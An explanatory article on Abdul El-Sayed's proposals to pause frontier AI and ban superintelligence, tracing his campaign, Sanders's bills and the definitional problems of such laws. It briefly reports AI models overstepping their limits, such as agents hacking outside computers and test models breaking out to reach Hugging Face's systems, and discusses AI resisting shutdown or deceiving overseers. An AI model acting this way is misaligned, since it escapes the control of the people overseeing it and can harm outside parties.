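# Abdul El-Sayed's call to pause frontier AI and ban superintelligence

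## Who El-Sayed is and what the debate is about

Abdul El-Sayed is an epidemiologist and Democratic politician who won a US Senate seat in Michigan on November 3, 2026. He takes office on January 3, 2027. He wants the federal government to halt work on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, permanently outlaw superintelligence, and seek a treaty under which China would do the same. Superintelligence, in the broad sense, means AI that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks. Many of the leading AI companies say they aim to build it.

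El-Sayed pressed the point again on December 3, after Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other technology companies backed a government call to replace the encryption that protects much of the internet. Stanton (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed puts billionaires on notice over AI crypto fears, MLB lockout* that El-Sayed welcomed the warning but questioned whether companies "poised to make trillions off of it" should control the future of AI. El-Sayed called for a pause on frontier research and a cabinet-level AI safety agency.

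Some of his opponents would regulate AI companies closely but let them keep working. Others want the United States to build as fast as it can, often because they expect China to. The policy dispute rests on several questions of fact: how likely a catastrophe is and how soon it might happen, whether anyone can write a ban precise enough to enforce, and whether China would sign one and keep to it.

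### From public health to the Senate

El-Sayed, 42, is the son of Egyptian immigrants and grew up around Detroit. He studied at the University of Michigan, earned a doctorate in public health at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar, and then earned a medical degree at Columbia, where he later taught epidemiology. He skipped residency, the hospital training that American doctors need for a license, so he has never practiced medicine. Critics attacked him over this in 2026 because he calls himself a physician.

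In 2015 the mayor of Detroit put El-Sayed, then 30, in charge of rebuilding the health department after the city's bankruptcy. From 2023 to 2025 he ran the health department of Wayne County, which contains Detroit, and started a program there to buy and cancel up to $700 million of residents' medical debt. The program had erased about $95 million by September 2026, though his campaign at one point presented the full $700 million as already erased.

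He first ran for office in 2018, when he sought the Democratic nomination for governor with the support of Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who leads the party's left wing. He lost to Gretchen Whitmer, now the governor, by 21 percentage points, according to Fortune (2026). He campaigned for Sanders's presidential bid in 2020, and Sanders endorsed him again in 2026. El-Sayed describes himself as a capitalist, not a socialist, though he has made proposals for public ownership of AI companies.

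The Senate seat came open because Gary Peters, the Democratic incumbent, decided to retire. Democrats had held it since 1979. El-Sayed quit his county job in April 2025 to run, and his main rivals for the nomination were Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, and Haley Stevens, a moderate member of the US House. According to a June 2026 comparison of their AI positions by the news site Bridge Michigan, McMorrow wanted independent safety reviews of AI models, and Stevens, who had worked on AI research and safety bills in Congress, stressed jobs and competition with China. Only El-Sayed called for public ownership. He first called for a pause in September, after winning the nomination.

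McMorrow withdrew in July, too late to take her name off the ballot, which left a contest between El-Sayed and Stevens in the August 4 primary. Solis (2026) reported in *Abdul El-Sayed squeaks out win over Haley Stevens* that the count was still too close to call when El-Sayed addressed his supporters that night. He finished with 48.5 percent to Stevens's 47.5, although Whitmer and Peters had both backed her. NPR's *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (2026) also gives a margin of about one point.

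His Republican opponent was Mike Rogers, a former congressman and FBI agent who had narrowly lost a Senate race in 2024. Rogers ran on tax cuts, domestic manufacturing and border security. On AI, he endorsed President Trump's policy framework and described the choice as "lead the charge or fall behind." El-Sayed ran on Medicare for All (government health insurance for everyone), higher taxes on billionaires and less corporate money in politics. The main campaign themes that Guillen (2026) listed on election night in *El-Sayed becomes first Muslim U.S. senator* did not include AI, and neither did NPR's list, so the result alone does not show whether voters supported a pause.

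During the general election campaign, Trump questioned El-Sayed's loyalty to the country and alleged, without substantiation, that he had extremist ties. Stevens, who had promised to support the Democratic ticket, endorsed Rogers two days before the vote, and several of her staff resigned, including her chief of staff. The last polls differed on how close the race was. Mesa (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects*, cited one poll that showed El-Sayed ahead by one point and another that showed him ahead by eleven.

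El-Sayed beat Rogers by about seven percentage points. With all precincts reporting, MIRS, a news service that covers Michigan government, reported 2,519,283 votes (52.5 percent) for El-Sayed and 2,178,966 (45.4 percent) for Rogers. State canvassers certified the results on November 23. Turnout was above 4.8 million, a record for a midterm in the state, according to the Michigan Secretary of State's *Michigan Board of State Canvassers certifies record-breaking 2026 General Election* (2026). El-Sayed will be the first Muslim senator, in a chamber where Republicans have just lost their majority.

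### Frontier AI, superintelligence and control

Developers train a modern AI model by running it over enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialized chips and adjusting the numbers inside it until its answers improve. *Frontier AI* refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and to the work of building their successors. OpenAI's GPT-4 was at the frontier in March 2023 and is now far behind it, so a law on frontier AI needs a way to define which systems it covers. One common proposal is a compute threshold, which applies the law to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

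By late 2026, frontier models had solved mathematical problems that no human had solved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that defends government networks, said so in a December 3 statement and warned of the consequences for digital security, Stanton reported. The agency did not see "an immediate and widespread threat" to current cryptography, but it urged companies and government to switch to newer methods faster.

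*Superintelligence* has no agreed definition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organized the two best-known petitions for a halt, has used two definitions in connection with the same petition. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* concerns systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks." A system that could beat every living mathematician and programmer but could not be trusted to run a small business might meet the "most" definition, but it would fail the "essentially all" one. Prosecutors would need a more precise definition than petitioners do, so it matters whose definition a bill contains.

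*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means AI that is less capable than superintelligence but can learn and apply knowledge of any subject about as well as a typical person. Some writers use the two terms almost interchangeably.

*Recursive self-improvement* is one route by which AI might get from the frontier to superintelligence. People now do AI research with growing help from AI. If AI systems took over the research, each generation would help design a more capable one that was better at research, and the pace would depend less on how many human scientists a company employs. The worry is that such progress could outpace the people who test the systems. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accused his former employer and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of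 Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026). An engineer who asks a model to fix some training code is already using AI to build AI, so anyone drafting a ban on recursive self-improvement has to decide where to draw the line between that and a fully automated laboratory.

*Loss of control* means a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. It differs from misuse, in which a system does what a user with terrible aims wants. El-Sayed combined the two in his September video, when he warned of products "that slip human control, that could fall into the wrong hands." Tighter security and limits on who may use a model help against misuse, but they do much less against a system that pursues goals its makers never intended, because such a system can cause harm even when its owner means well. Common Dreams referred to reports that OpenAI's AI agents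 (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had hacked into outside computers. An incident like that is a failure of restraint, but it is not a full loss of control as long as engineers can still find the agents and switch them off.

People who fear superintelligence think this last safeguard, human oversight, would fail. Overseers need to notice a problem and be able to act on it, and a system that outperforms them at programming, planning and persuasion might prevent both. Whether such a system would try to do so is among the most disputed questions in the field.

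A *pause* is a temporary halt to training or releasing frontier AI that ends when stated conditions are met, while a *ban* is a prohibition with no end date. As El-Sayed uses the terms, they also apply to different things. A pause on frontier AI would stop companies from making their next model, even if it were only slightly better than the last. A ban on superintelligence alone would let them keep improving their models up to the threshold of superintelligence, which they might not be able to identify in advance. El-Sayed wants both, and his ban would also cover recursive self-improvement.

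### Six months, then a prohibition

The idea of a halt reached a wide public in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter drafted by the Future of Life Institute, researchers and executives asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described the laboratories as being in "an out-of-control race" (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, 2023). Bengio, who signed it, founded Mila, a Canadian research institute, and is among the most cited scientists in the field. Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so signatories (Kahn, 2023), and the total later passed 30,000.

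In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute said it did not want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. The pause was aimed at the few companies able to train such large models, and the institute suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a possible dividing line. It cited as a precedent the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, agreed on rules for safely resuming the work.

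The organizers of the 2023 letter conceded that new oversight would "undoubtedly take longer" than six months, and hoped a pause would build the political will for it. They answered the objection about foreign rivals by arguing that half a year was too little time for anyone else to catch up. That was a reasonable reply for a six-month pause, but it doesn't apply to a halt of several years or a permanent ban, which partly explains why El-Sayed's plan needs a treaty with China when the letter did not.

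No leading laboratory announced a pause. The institute thought companies might like to pause but felt "competitive pressure" to keep going. If that is right, a voluntary appeal was always likely to fail, because the first company to stop would fall behind its competitors. Activists kept campaigning, and that May Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI to press for an international agreement and an agency to oversee it.

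On October 22, 2025, the institute tried again with a shorter, more drastic statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with "strong public buy-in" and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep control of it. The unusual mix of signatories made news by itself. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex alongside Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI. Bengio and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

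The signatories disagreed about whether the statement called for a ban. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban" and contrasted it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who had also helped with the 2023 letter, said in the institute's press release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense," only a demand for adequate safety measures. Both readings are partly right, because the prohibition has no end date but can be lifted if its conditions are met. How much it forbids in practice depends on how hard those conditions are to meet.

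That is difficult to judge, because neither condition comes with a test. Scientists rarely agree unanimously on important questions, so somebody would have to decide how many dissenters a "broad" consensus allows and whether researchers employed by AI companies count. "Public buy-in" could mean a favorable poll, an act of Congress or a referendum. The vagueness was probably an advantage for a statement meant to show how many people object to the race, since it let Bannon and Hinton sign the same text. But a senator who wants to turn the demand into law has to settle these questions. El-Sayed has settled one of them by going further than the statement did. He would ban superintelligence permanently and allow only the pause on frontier AI to be lifted if conditions are met.

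## How his position moved from public ownership to a pause

El-Sayed began 2026 with a much narrower complaint about AI. Developers had proposed at least 15 data centers in Michigan over the previous year, and many residents worried about their electric bills and water. Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the largest ones train and run AI models. His campaign told the weekly Metro Times that one of the proposed sites, a 1.4-gigawatt project for Oracle and OpenAI, would use more electricity than all of Detroit.

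On January 8 he released *Terms of Engagement for Data Centers*, a list of eight conditions for these projects (Abdul for U.S. Senate, 2026). The Gander (2026), a Michigan news site, called him the first candidate in the race with a detailed plan to rein them in. Companies would have to pay for their own power rather than pass the cost on to other customers, use cooling systems that recirculate water, and create the local jobs they promise or pay a penalty. Utilities could not use the projects to get around clean energy laws or let the grid become less reliable. Towns would get a real say in approvals and binding agreements for improvements such as buried power lines.

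None of the eight conditions concerned what the computers would do, so a company that met them all could have trained a model of any power at the site. El-Sayed told Planet Detroit (2026) that he wanted the terms to guide local decisions and federal law, though he doubted he could get data center legislation passed until Trump left office. He also said the projects raised a "foundational question" about the influence of large corporations on politics, and he objected that both parties in Michigan supported tax breaks for them. He has repeated that objection since, though his proposed remedies have changed.

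### Half the stock and a majority of the board

In early June, Sanders proposed the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the federal government half of each of the country's largest AI companies. The companies would pay a one-time 50 percent tax in stock, and a public investment fund would hold the shares. Sanders argued that the public deserved a cut because AI investors were profiting from humanity's "collective intelligence." The New Republic's *A Michigan Dem Just Dropped an AI Plan Even Tougher Than Bernie’s* gives an estimate that the tax would raise $7 trillion for social programs, and says Americans would also receive a yearly dividend.

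El-Sayed backed the idea on June 9 in an interview with Bridge Michigan, and Washington Examiner's *Michigan Senate candidate agrees with Sanders on public ownership of AI firms* (2026) carried his remarks the next day. He thought ownership needed to come with enforcement, saying that owning half the stock "doesn't help you" if nobody enforces the safety rules and a catastrophe follows. He wanted the government to regulate AI companies as public utilities, and suggested federal bank supervision as another model, because he said no other industry could "cause human demise to the level that AI is offering." He was already describing AI as a threat to human survival three months before he called for a pause.

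McMorrow's spokesperson answered that utility regulation in Michigan was "slow, often unaccountable, and somehow always more expensive." The point about speed is serious. A utility commission can take months over a rate case because electricity changes little from one year to the next, whereas AI models change a lot.

El-Sayed turned his remarks into a platform, AI Under Democracy, on June 29. Common Dreams later dated it to July, but El-Sayed and the address of the campaign's web page both give June. According to Abdul for U.S. Senate's *Dr. Abdul El-Sayed Announces AI Policy Platform*, the platform has 22 proposals. The full text, Abdul for U.S. Senate's *First, Do No Harm*, has three parts, which cover who governs AI companies, who profits from them, and what they may release.

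Every company that develops frontier AI would have to be a public benefit corporation, a legal form that obliges directors to balance the public interest against profit. Its charter would also have to include "first, do no harm" as an operating standard. The legal form alone might not change much, since Anthropic has always had it and OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025.

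The rule on boards would change far more. The public would choose half the seats plus one, by appointment or election, so on a board of ten the shareholders would fill four. Public directors could never go on to work for a major technology company. El-Sayed cited Norway's role in the energy company Equinor and the public-interest directors of the Federal Reserve as precedents. He left open who would make the appointments. If the president made them, Trump could choose the majority on every frontier AI board in the country, and El-Sayed has said Trump can't be trusted on AI.

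Under El-Sayed's plank, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta would have to give up their controlling interests in frontier AI within a set period. He argued that these companies were buying into AI to control the next technology before it threatened their existing businesses. He cited Google's stake in Anthropic and Microsoft's in OpenAI, but those are minority stakes, so a rule about "controlling interests" might not cover them. It would clearly cover Google's own AI laboratory, which Google would have to spin off or sell. When El-Sayed restated the plank in October, he dropped the word "controlling" and called for separating all frontier laboratories from the technology giants.

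El-Sayed adopted Sanders's 50 percent stake and said the proceeds should fund an annual dividend to every American. He added an automation levy, a tax on companies based on how many workers they replace with AI. The levy would pay for free education and apprenticeships, longer and larger unemployment benefits, loans to small businesses, and wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a lower-paid one. (The New Republic described most of this as a use of Sanders's fund, but the platform assigns it to the levy.) The tax would be hard to calculate because a firm that doubles its business without hiring may have replaced as many workers as one that lays off ten clerks and installs software, but no one can identify the people it would otherwise have hired.

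El-Sayed, an epidemiologist, borrows from medicine in his safety rules. An independent agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate frontier models before release, and outside testers would try to provoke them into deceiving, manipulating or coercing people. Companies would report harms to regulators the way drug makers report side effects. They would also work with federal health and emergency agencies to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Sellers of AI chips would have to know who their buyers were.

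Another rule would require companies to meet interpretability standards, meaning that people can work out why a model gave the answer it did. Researchers still can't do this fully for any frontier model. A strict version of the rule would have kept new frontier models off the market until researchers could, which comes close to a pause on releases. El-Sayed did not present it that way, and a mild version might require only better documentation.

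Finally, the platform lists forbidden uses of AI, the "AI No-Gos." AI could not deny medical care, fire weapons autonomously, conduct warrantless surveillance, replace human oversight in life-or-death decisions, or decide whom to hire or fire. These rules apply to whoever uses a model and would not have limited how capable a company could make it.

El-Sayed described his plan as a step beyond Sanders's, from public ownership to public control, and his campaign called him the first to propose public control of AI. The difference is smaller than that suggests, because Sanders's bill would already have given the government some control as well as dividends. Sanders had written that the government would use its voting shares, and "an equal representation on each company's board," to block harmful decisions. With El-Sayed's majority instead of half the votes, the government could also order a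 company to act, such as by spending more on safety research or delaying a model.

In his June platform, El-Sayed did not ask for a halt in the United States, but his aims for a treaty included an authority to pause dangerous development. For AI that builds other AI, he asked only for the same safety review as the models it produces, with limits on how far AI agents could create more agents.

### From guardrails to a halt

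El-Sayed's position first appeared to shift on data centers. In June, he had not joined Sanders in calling for a national moratorium on building them. He told Bridge Michigan that companies would keep chasing projects even under a moratorium, and that communities needed a federal floor of protections. By early August he had held a rally outside the OpenAI and Oracle campus in Saline Township, where he said that "we cannot approve any more of these until we have federal-level guardrails," according to NPR's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines*. Like his later demand about AI models, this one called for a halt until rules were in place.

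Sanders again moved before El-Sayed, urging a pause on AI development itself in August. Axios asked possible Democratic candidates for president in 2028 about the proposal for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026). None embraced it, though almost none criticized it either. Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, came closest to an objection, saying, "A pause is fine — but then what?" In early September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

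Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on social media that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly." He said that AI's builders "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Other Anthropic researchers gave similar warnings that week, according to the Washington Examiner's *El Sayed cites Anthropic researchers’ existential warning in call for AI pause*.

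El-Sayed posted a video the next day. He told viewers they had probably never heard of Coxon until that morning, but should pay attention to why he had quit. El-Sayed said that AI Under Democracy, then ten weeks old, did not go far enough, and he called for a pause, Common Dreams reported. He argued that companies were improving AI faster than anyone was making it safe, and that competition with China or with each other did not justify the risk. He said the pace of development must not outpace "the pace of risk," but presumably meant the pace of safety, the phrase he used on television four days later. In an interview with the Washington Sun, he called the situation a "break glass moment."

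He continued to support public ownership. On September 11, he held a town hall with students at Michigan State University. Roth (2026), in *El-Sayed says students want restrictions on 'existential risk' of AI*, summarized his position as regulating AI companies like public utilities, with partial public ownership and elected or appointed board members. This was the June plan, which he had called inadequate two days before the town hall.

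On September 13, El-Sayed appeared on CBS's *Face the Nation*. The day before, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a three-point plan for "pacing the frontier" and urged AI companies to proceed with caution. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed. El-Sayed argued that the decision should not be theirs. CBS News' *Abdul El-Sayed says public oversight needed on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that without public oversight, companies would build the technology to serve "the interests of a few" at the expense of most people's well-being.

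El-Sayed called for a pause within a day of Coxon's resignation and named it as the prompt. He had already raised the possibility that AI might kill people on an enormous scale. In June he had spoken of "human demise," and he had written in his platform that AI could destroy us "economically, socially, politically, and physically." Over the summer he seems to have lost confidence that regulators could catch up while companies kept building. A warning from inside a leading laboratory is some evidence that they can't, because employees can see work the public can't. It is weaker evidence about the size of the danger, on which insiders disagree.

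Politics may also have contributed to the change. Sanders, his most important ally, had endorsed a pause the month before and introduced a bill the week before, and El-Sayed no longer had a primary to win. In each of his two major moves on AI, in June and in September, El-Sayed followed Sanders within a few weeks and then asked for more. The two men share a view of corporate power that would lead them to similar conclusions, so this pattern doesn't make him insincere. But Coxon's resignation may have determined the date of the announcement more than its content.

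*AI Under Control* (Avachat, 2026), the longer plan, appeared on the campaign's website on October 13, with El-Sayed speaking in the first person. He now called a pause the "absolute minimum" and added a permanent ban on superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. He also used Amodei's and Altman's calls for caution to argue that Congress has to act, since the heads of the laboratories say the industry should slow down but no company can stop the race alone.

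He has continued to call for a pause since winning. In his December 3 statement, which followed the warning about encryption, he wrote that elected officials, "not Silicon Valley billionaires," are responsible for Americans' safety. Besides the pause and the new agency, he called for "rethinking the incentives driving this tech entirely," according to Stanton. The passages Stanton quotes do not mention public ownership by name, although the line about incentives may refer to it.

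### Whether the two platforms fit together

AI Under Democracy would give every American a share of the profits from AI, and a pause would hold back some of those profits. El-Sayed wants both the plan and the pause. He presented the October policies as coming "on top of" the June ones, and in the same document he repeated his demands for half the equity and a dividend. He did not explain there how a pause would affect the dividend.

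A pause on training and releasing new models might have little immediate effect on AI companies' business. They could still sell their existing models and would save the cost of training the next generation, so their profits could even rise for a while. But their stock could lose value, because investors are paying largely for products that do not exist yet.

If half of the companies is worth $7 trillion, the public's share comes to about $20,000 for each of some 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 3 percent a year, each person would get about $600. If a pause lowered the companies' value by a third, the public would lose more than $2 trillion on paper, and the yearly payment would fall to about $400. Nobody knows how much value the companies would actually lose, but a short pause with a clear end would presumably do less damage than one that investors expected to last for years.

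The permanent ban could cost more than a pause, which only delays profits. It would give up for good whatever superintelligence would have earned, and much of the enthusiasm for AI stocks comes from the hope of building something like it. A pause is less of a problem for the automation levy. If it slows the replacement of workers, the levy raises less money, but fewer people need the retraining and wage insurance it funds.

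Public ownership could also weaken a pause. People who receive a yearly dividend have a reason to want the pause lifted early, and so do the politicians who answer to them. Norway's stake in Equinor, El-Sayed's own example, for instance, gives Norwegians a large income from oil, and the company has kept pumping it. A government with no shares in AI companies might find it easier to keep them from developing frontier AI.

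On the other hand, a publicly chosen majority on each board could stop a training run without waiting for Congress or a court. It could also make the end of a pause less dangerous. This is probably the best case for combining the two platforms, and El-Sayed's remarks point toward it. In September he said the risk should not rest with corporations whose incentives "are driven by their greed rather than our well-being." If the race for profit is what makes companies careless, then a pause by itself only postpones the trouble, because the same companies would start racing again on the day it ended. Changing who controls them in the meantime would be one answer to Emanuel's "then what?" (Emanuel himself was thinking about energy policy.)

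The argument depends on public directors caring more about safety than the dividend or whoever appointed them. The "first, do no harm" charter would encourage this, but a director could believe that delay was the greater harm if a new model seemed likely to lead to better cancer drugs. El-Sayed's June remark about owning half the stock suggests that he would choose safety over the dividend. If a stake in the companies is worthless after a catastrophe, it is reasonable to accept a smaller dividend to avoid one, though he did not make that argument to voters in either platform.

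## What the pause and the ban would require

El-Sayed built *AI Under Control* on the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In the version that Avachat posted on the campaign's website, he said his policies "go further where the bill stops." Sanders and Casar announced the bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, and unveiled it on September 23. El-Sayed's call for a pause came between those dates.

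### The bill he started from

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is AI that could "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity," for instance by overthrowing the US government. The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind.

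The word "match" in the summary would extend the ban to AI that only equals people across many subjects, which is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The September 3 announcement, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, refers instead to systems that "surpass human intelligence," and ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) also describes AI that exceeds human ability. OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman was right, the bill could outlaw a product that people already use.

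The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics." These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This part of the bill might be the first to apply in practice, because a model can mislead a tester long before it could overthrow a government.

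Development of advanced AI would pause until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The summary sets no deadline, so a president who was slow to set up the agency could prolong the pause for years. A president who disliked the pause could end it quickly by staffing the agency with industry allies who would issue weak rules. After the pause, companies would have to submit a plan to the agency before developing an advanced model and get its final approval before releasing the model publicly. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and expressed enthusiasm about possible medical breakthroughs, Roll Call reported.

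The agency would be a cabinet department, the Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use. If a system could subvert a shutdown command or carry out unauthorized cyberattacks, the department would supervise the removal of that capability. This may be difficult, because a model trained to refuse a task often keeps the underlying ability, and users find ways to bring it out. If a company built a superintelligence despite the ban, the department would supervise the system's destruction.

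The government would dissolve any company that violated the pause or the ban, or tried to get around either, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty." Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Because the penalties also cover the pause, an executive who approved a forbidden training run could go to prison even if the resulting model was harmless.

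The bill would also commit the United States to preventing superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, cooperation with allies and export controls. In Grabien's interview clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar compared this to Cold War agreements. The American pause would take effect whether or not other countries signed an agreement. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

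### The freeze and what would lift it

El-Sayed would freeze both the training and the release of the most powerful AI systems until real safety rules and enforcement exist. He put this pause and his bans under the heading "Hit the Brakes," a slogan he shares with the bill's sponsors. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) quotes the line "You hit the brakes" about the bill.

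To slow progress much, the freeze would have to cover training as well as release. A company barred only from selling models could still use each one internally to help build the next, and the public might not know how far it had got. Existing products could presumably stay on the market, since El-Sayed's plank does not call for withdrawing them. Elsewhere in the same document, though, he demands an end to "any further AI development" until guardrails are in place. Taken literally, that would stop a hospital from building a small model to read X-rays. The plank is limited to the most powerful systems, so he probably means only those.

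El-Sayed would also require independent scientists to certify safety before the pause could end, a condition missing from the sponsors' summary. This would guard against a compliant agency ending the pause by issuing weak rules. El-Sayed does not say who would choose the scientists or how many would have to agree. It is also unclear what they would certify, because if nobody may train a new frontier model, they would have no new model to test.

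Drug regulation avoids this problem because a company may develop a drug and test it in trials before seeking approval. The bill takes a roughly similar approach after the pause, with one review before development and another before release. El-Sayed could combine the two approaches. Scientists could certify that the rules, the tests and the means of shutting a model down were good enough for development to resume, and the agency could then judge each model separately. That would be demanding, but scientists could do it without vouching for systems that do not exist yet.

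El-Sayed, an epidemiologist, says near the top of his platform that development must stop until guardrails "ensure all risks to human safety are eliminated." No honest scientist could certify that a car or a vaccine is free of all risk, let alone a general-purpose AI system. The Food and Drug Administration, on which he modeled part of his June plan, approves drugs that sometimes kill patients because it judges that they help far more people than they harm.

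If El-Sayed means the sentence literally, the pause would amount to a permanent ban on anything more capable than today's models, and his separate ban on superintelligence would be almost redundant. If he means it as campaign emphasis, the conditions for lifting the pause are the rules, enforcement and certification listed in the plank. The second reading fits the plan better, because the plan specifies who can lift the pause, which would make little sense if nobody could. But the scientists would have very different jobs under the two readings, and a senator drafting a bill would have to choose between them.

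He may mean only that the risk of a catastrophe must be gone, but even that is too strict, because a certificate would have to rule out everything a system might ever do. Regulators of other dangerous technologies usually accept a tolerable level of risk. American nuclear regulators, for instance, use a benchmark of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer severe damage. A numerical limit for AI would at least be possible to meet, though nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a model in a way that most experts would accept.

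### Why new data centers would wait

El-Sayed says briefly that new AI data centers would also have to wait during the pause. The idea comes from an earlier U.S. Senate bill, S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on March 25 and announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. According to Noor's *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, the two said that halting construction would allow time for strong federal guardrails.

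S. 4214 covers any site that one owner uses to develop or run AI models "at scale." It also covers sites that draw more than 20 megawatts if they use liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. AI chips use far more power and produce far more heat than ordinary ones, so these features help to identify an AI data center whatever its owner says it is for. A liquid-cooled center above 20 megawatts that does no AI work could also be covered. The 1.4-gigawatt project for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan is 70 times the 20-megawatt threshold.

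Once the bill became law, companies could not start or continue building or upgrading such sites. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required federal review and approval of AI products before release, ensured that workers shared in the economic gains from AI, and included policies to prevent job losses. The laws would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise consumers' electric bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and that they created union jobs and won the approval of nearby communities. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium explicitly, so it would continue indefinitely if Congress did nothing.

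Several of these conditions resemble the terms El-Sayed set for data centers in January. But in October he made the wait on construction part of the pause on frontier AI, which suggests that building could resume once scientists had certified safety, even if no law on union jobs or electric bills had passed. He also refers only to "new" data centers, which may leave out the half-finished buildings and upgrades that S. 4214 would stop.

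Combining a halt on construction with a pause on training makes sense because companies that kept building during a two-year pause would come out of it with much more computing power, and could immediately train models far beyond the ones regulators had been studying. Buildings are also easier to check than software, since a construction site the size of a small town is hard to hide. S. 4214 would let the secretary of energy inspect sites and issue subpoenas.

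The disadvantage is that data centers run existing models as well as train new ones. A shortage of computing power would affect the hospitals, schools and small firms that use existing AI, and Casar wants to protect those uses. S. 4214 would also prohibit exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries have such laws, so this would probably stop most American exports of AI chips. El-Sayed's plank on the pause does not include that export rule.

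### What would stay illegal after the pause

El-Sayed's permanent ban would cover any AI that "outthinks humans across most tasks" and any that might escape human control. Like Sanders and Casar, he has one test for intelligence and one for danger. His intelligence test is slightly narrower than the one in their summary, since a system would have to outperform people, not just match them. His danger test is much broader, since it would cover a model that could escape its operators' control even if it couldn't disempower humanity.

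Some models might already have escaped human control, if leaving a test environment counts. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One exploited a previously unknown software flaw, according to Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try*. El-Sayed cites the breach as a reason for his plan but does not say whether his ban would apply to the models involved.

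El-Sayed would also ban recursive self-improvement, to keep companies from creating superintelligence without knowing it. If "AI itself takes control of AI frontier research," as he puts it, people would have little time between models to notice where progress was heading.

The closest provision in the bill is the precursor about AI that can modify its own functions, but El-Sayed's rule covers what a company does rather than what a model can do. A company that ran 10,000 copies of a model to design its successor might comply with the bill's rule if none of the copies ever changed itself, but it would clearly violate El-Sayed's. His phrase "takes control" implies that human researchers could keep using AI to help with their code, though he does not say how much help would be too much.

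El-Sayed then lists three warning signs: AI that resists shutdown, deceives its overseers or helps build weapons of mass destruction. He would bar anyone from funding, "hoarding" or releasing such systems. The funding rule would extend liability to investors, and the hoarding rule seems aimed at companies that keep a dangerous model for their own use instead of selling it. The bill's list of precursors also includes deception and help with weapons.

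In the same plank, he says developers must prove that their AI is safe. Superintelligence would stay illegal even if a developer could prove it safe, so the requirement must apply to less capable systems. This is another sign that El-Sayed expects frontier development to resume someday. He has in mind a long-term arrangement in which companies may build better models if they show that each one is safe, but may never build superintelligence.

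### Shutdown drills, inspectors and a 24-hour deadline

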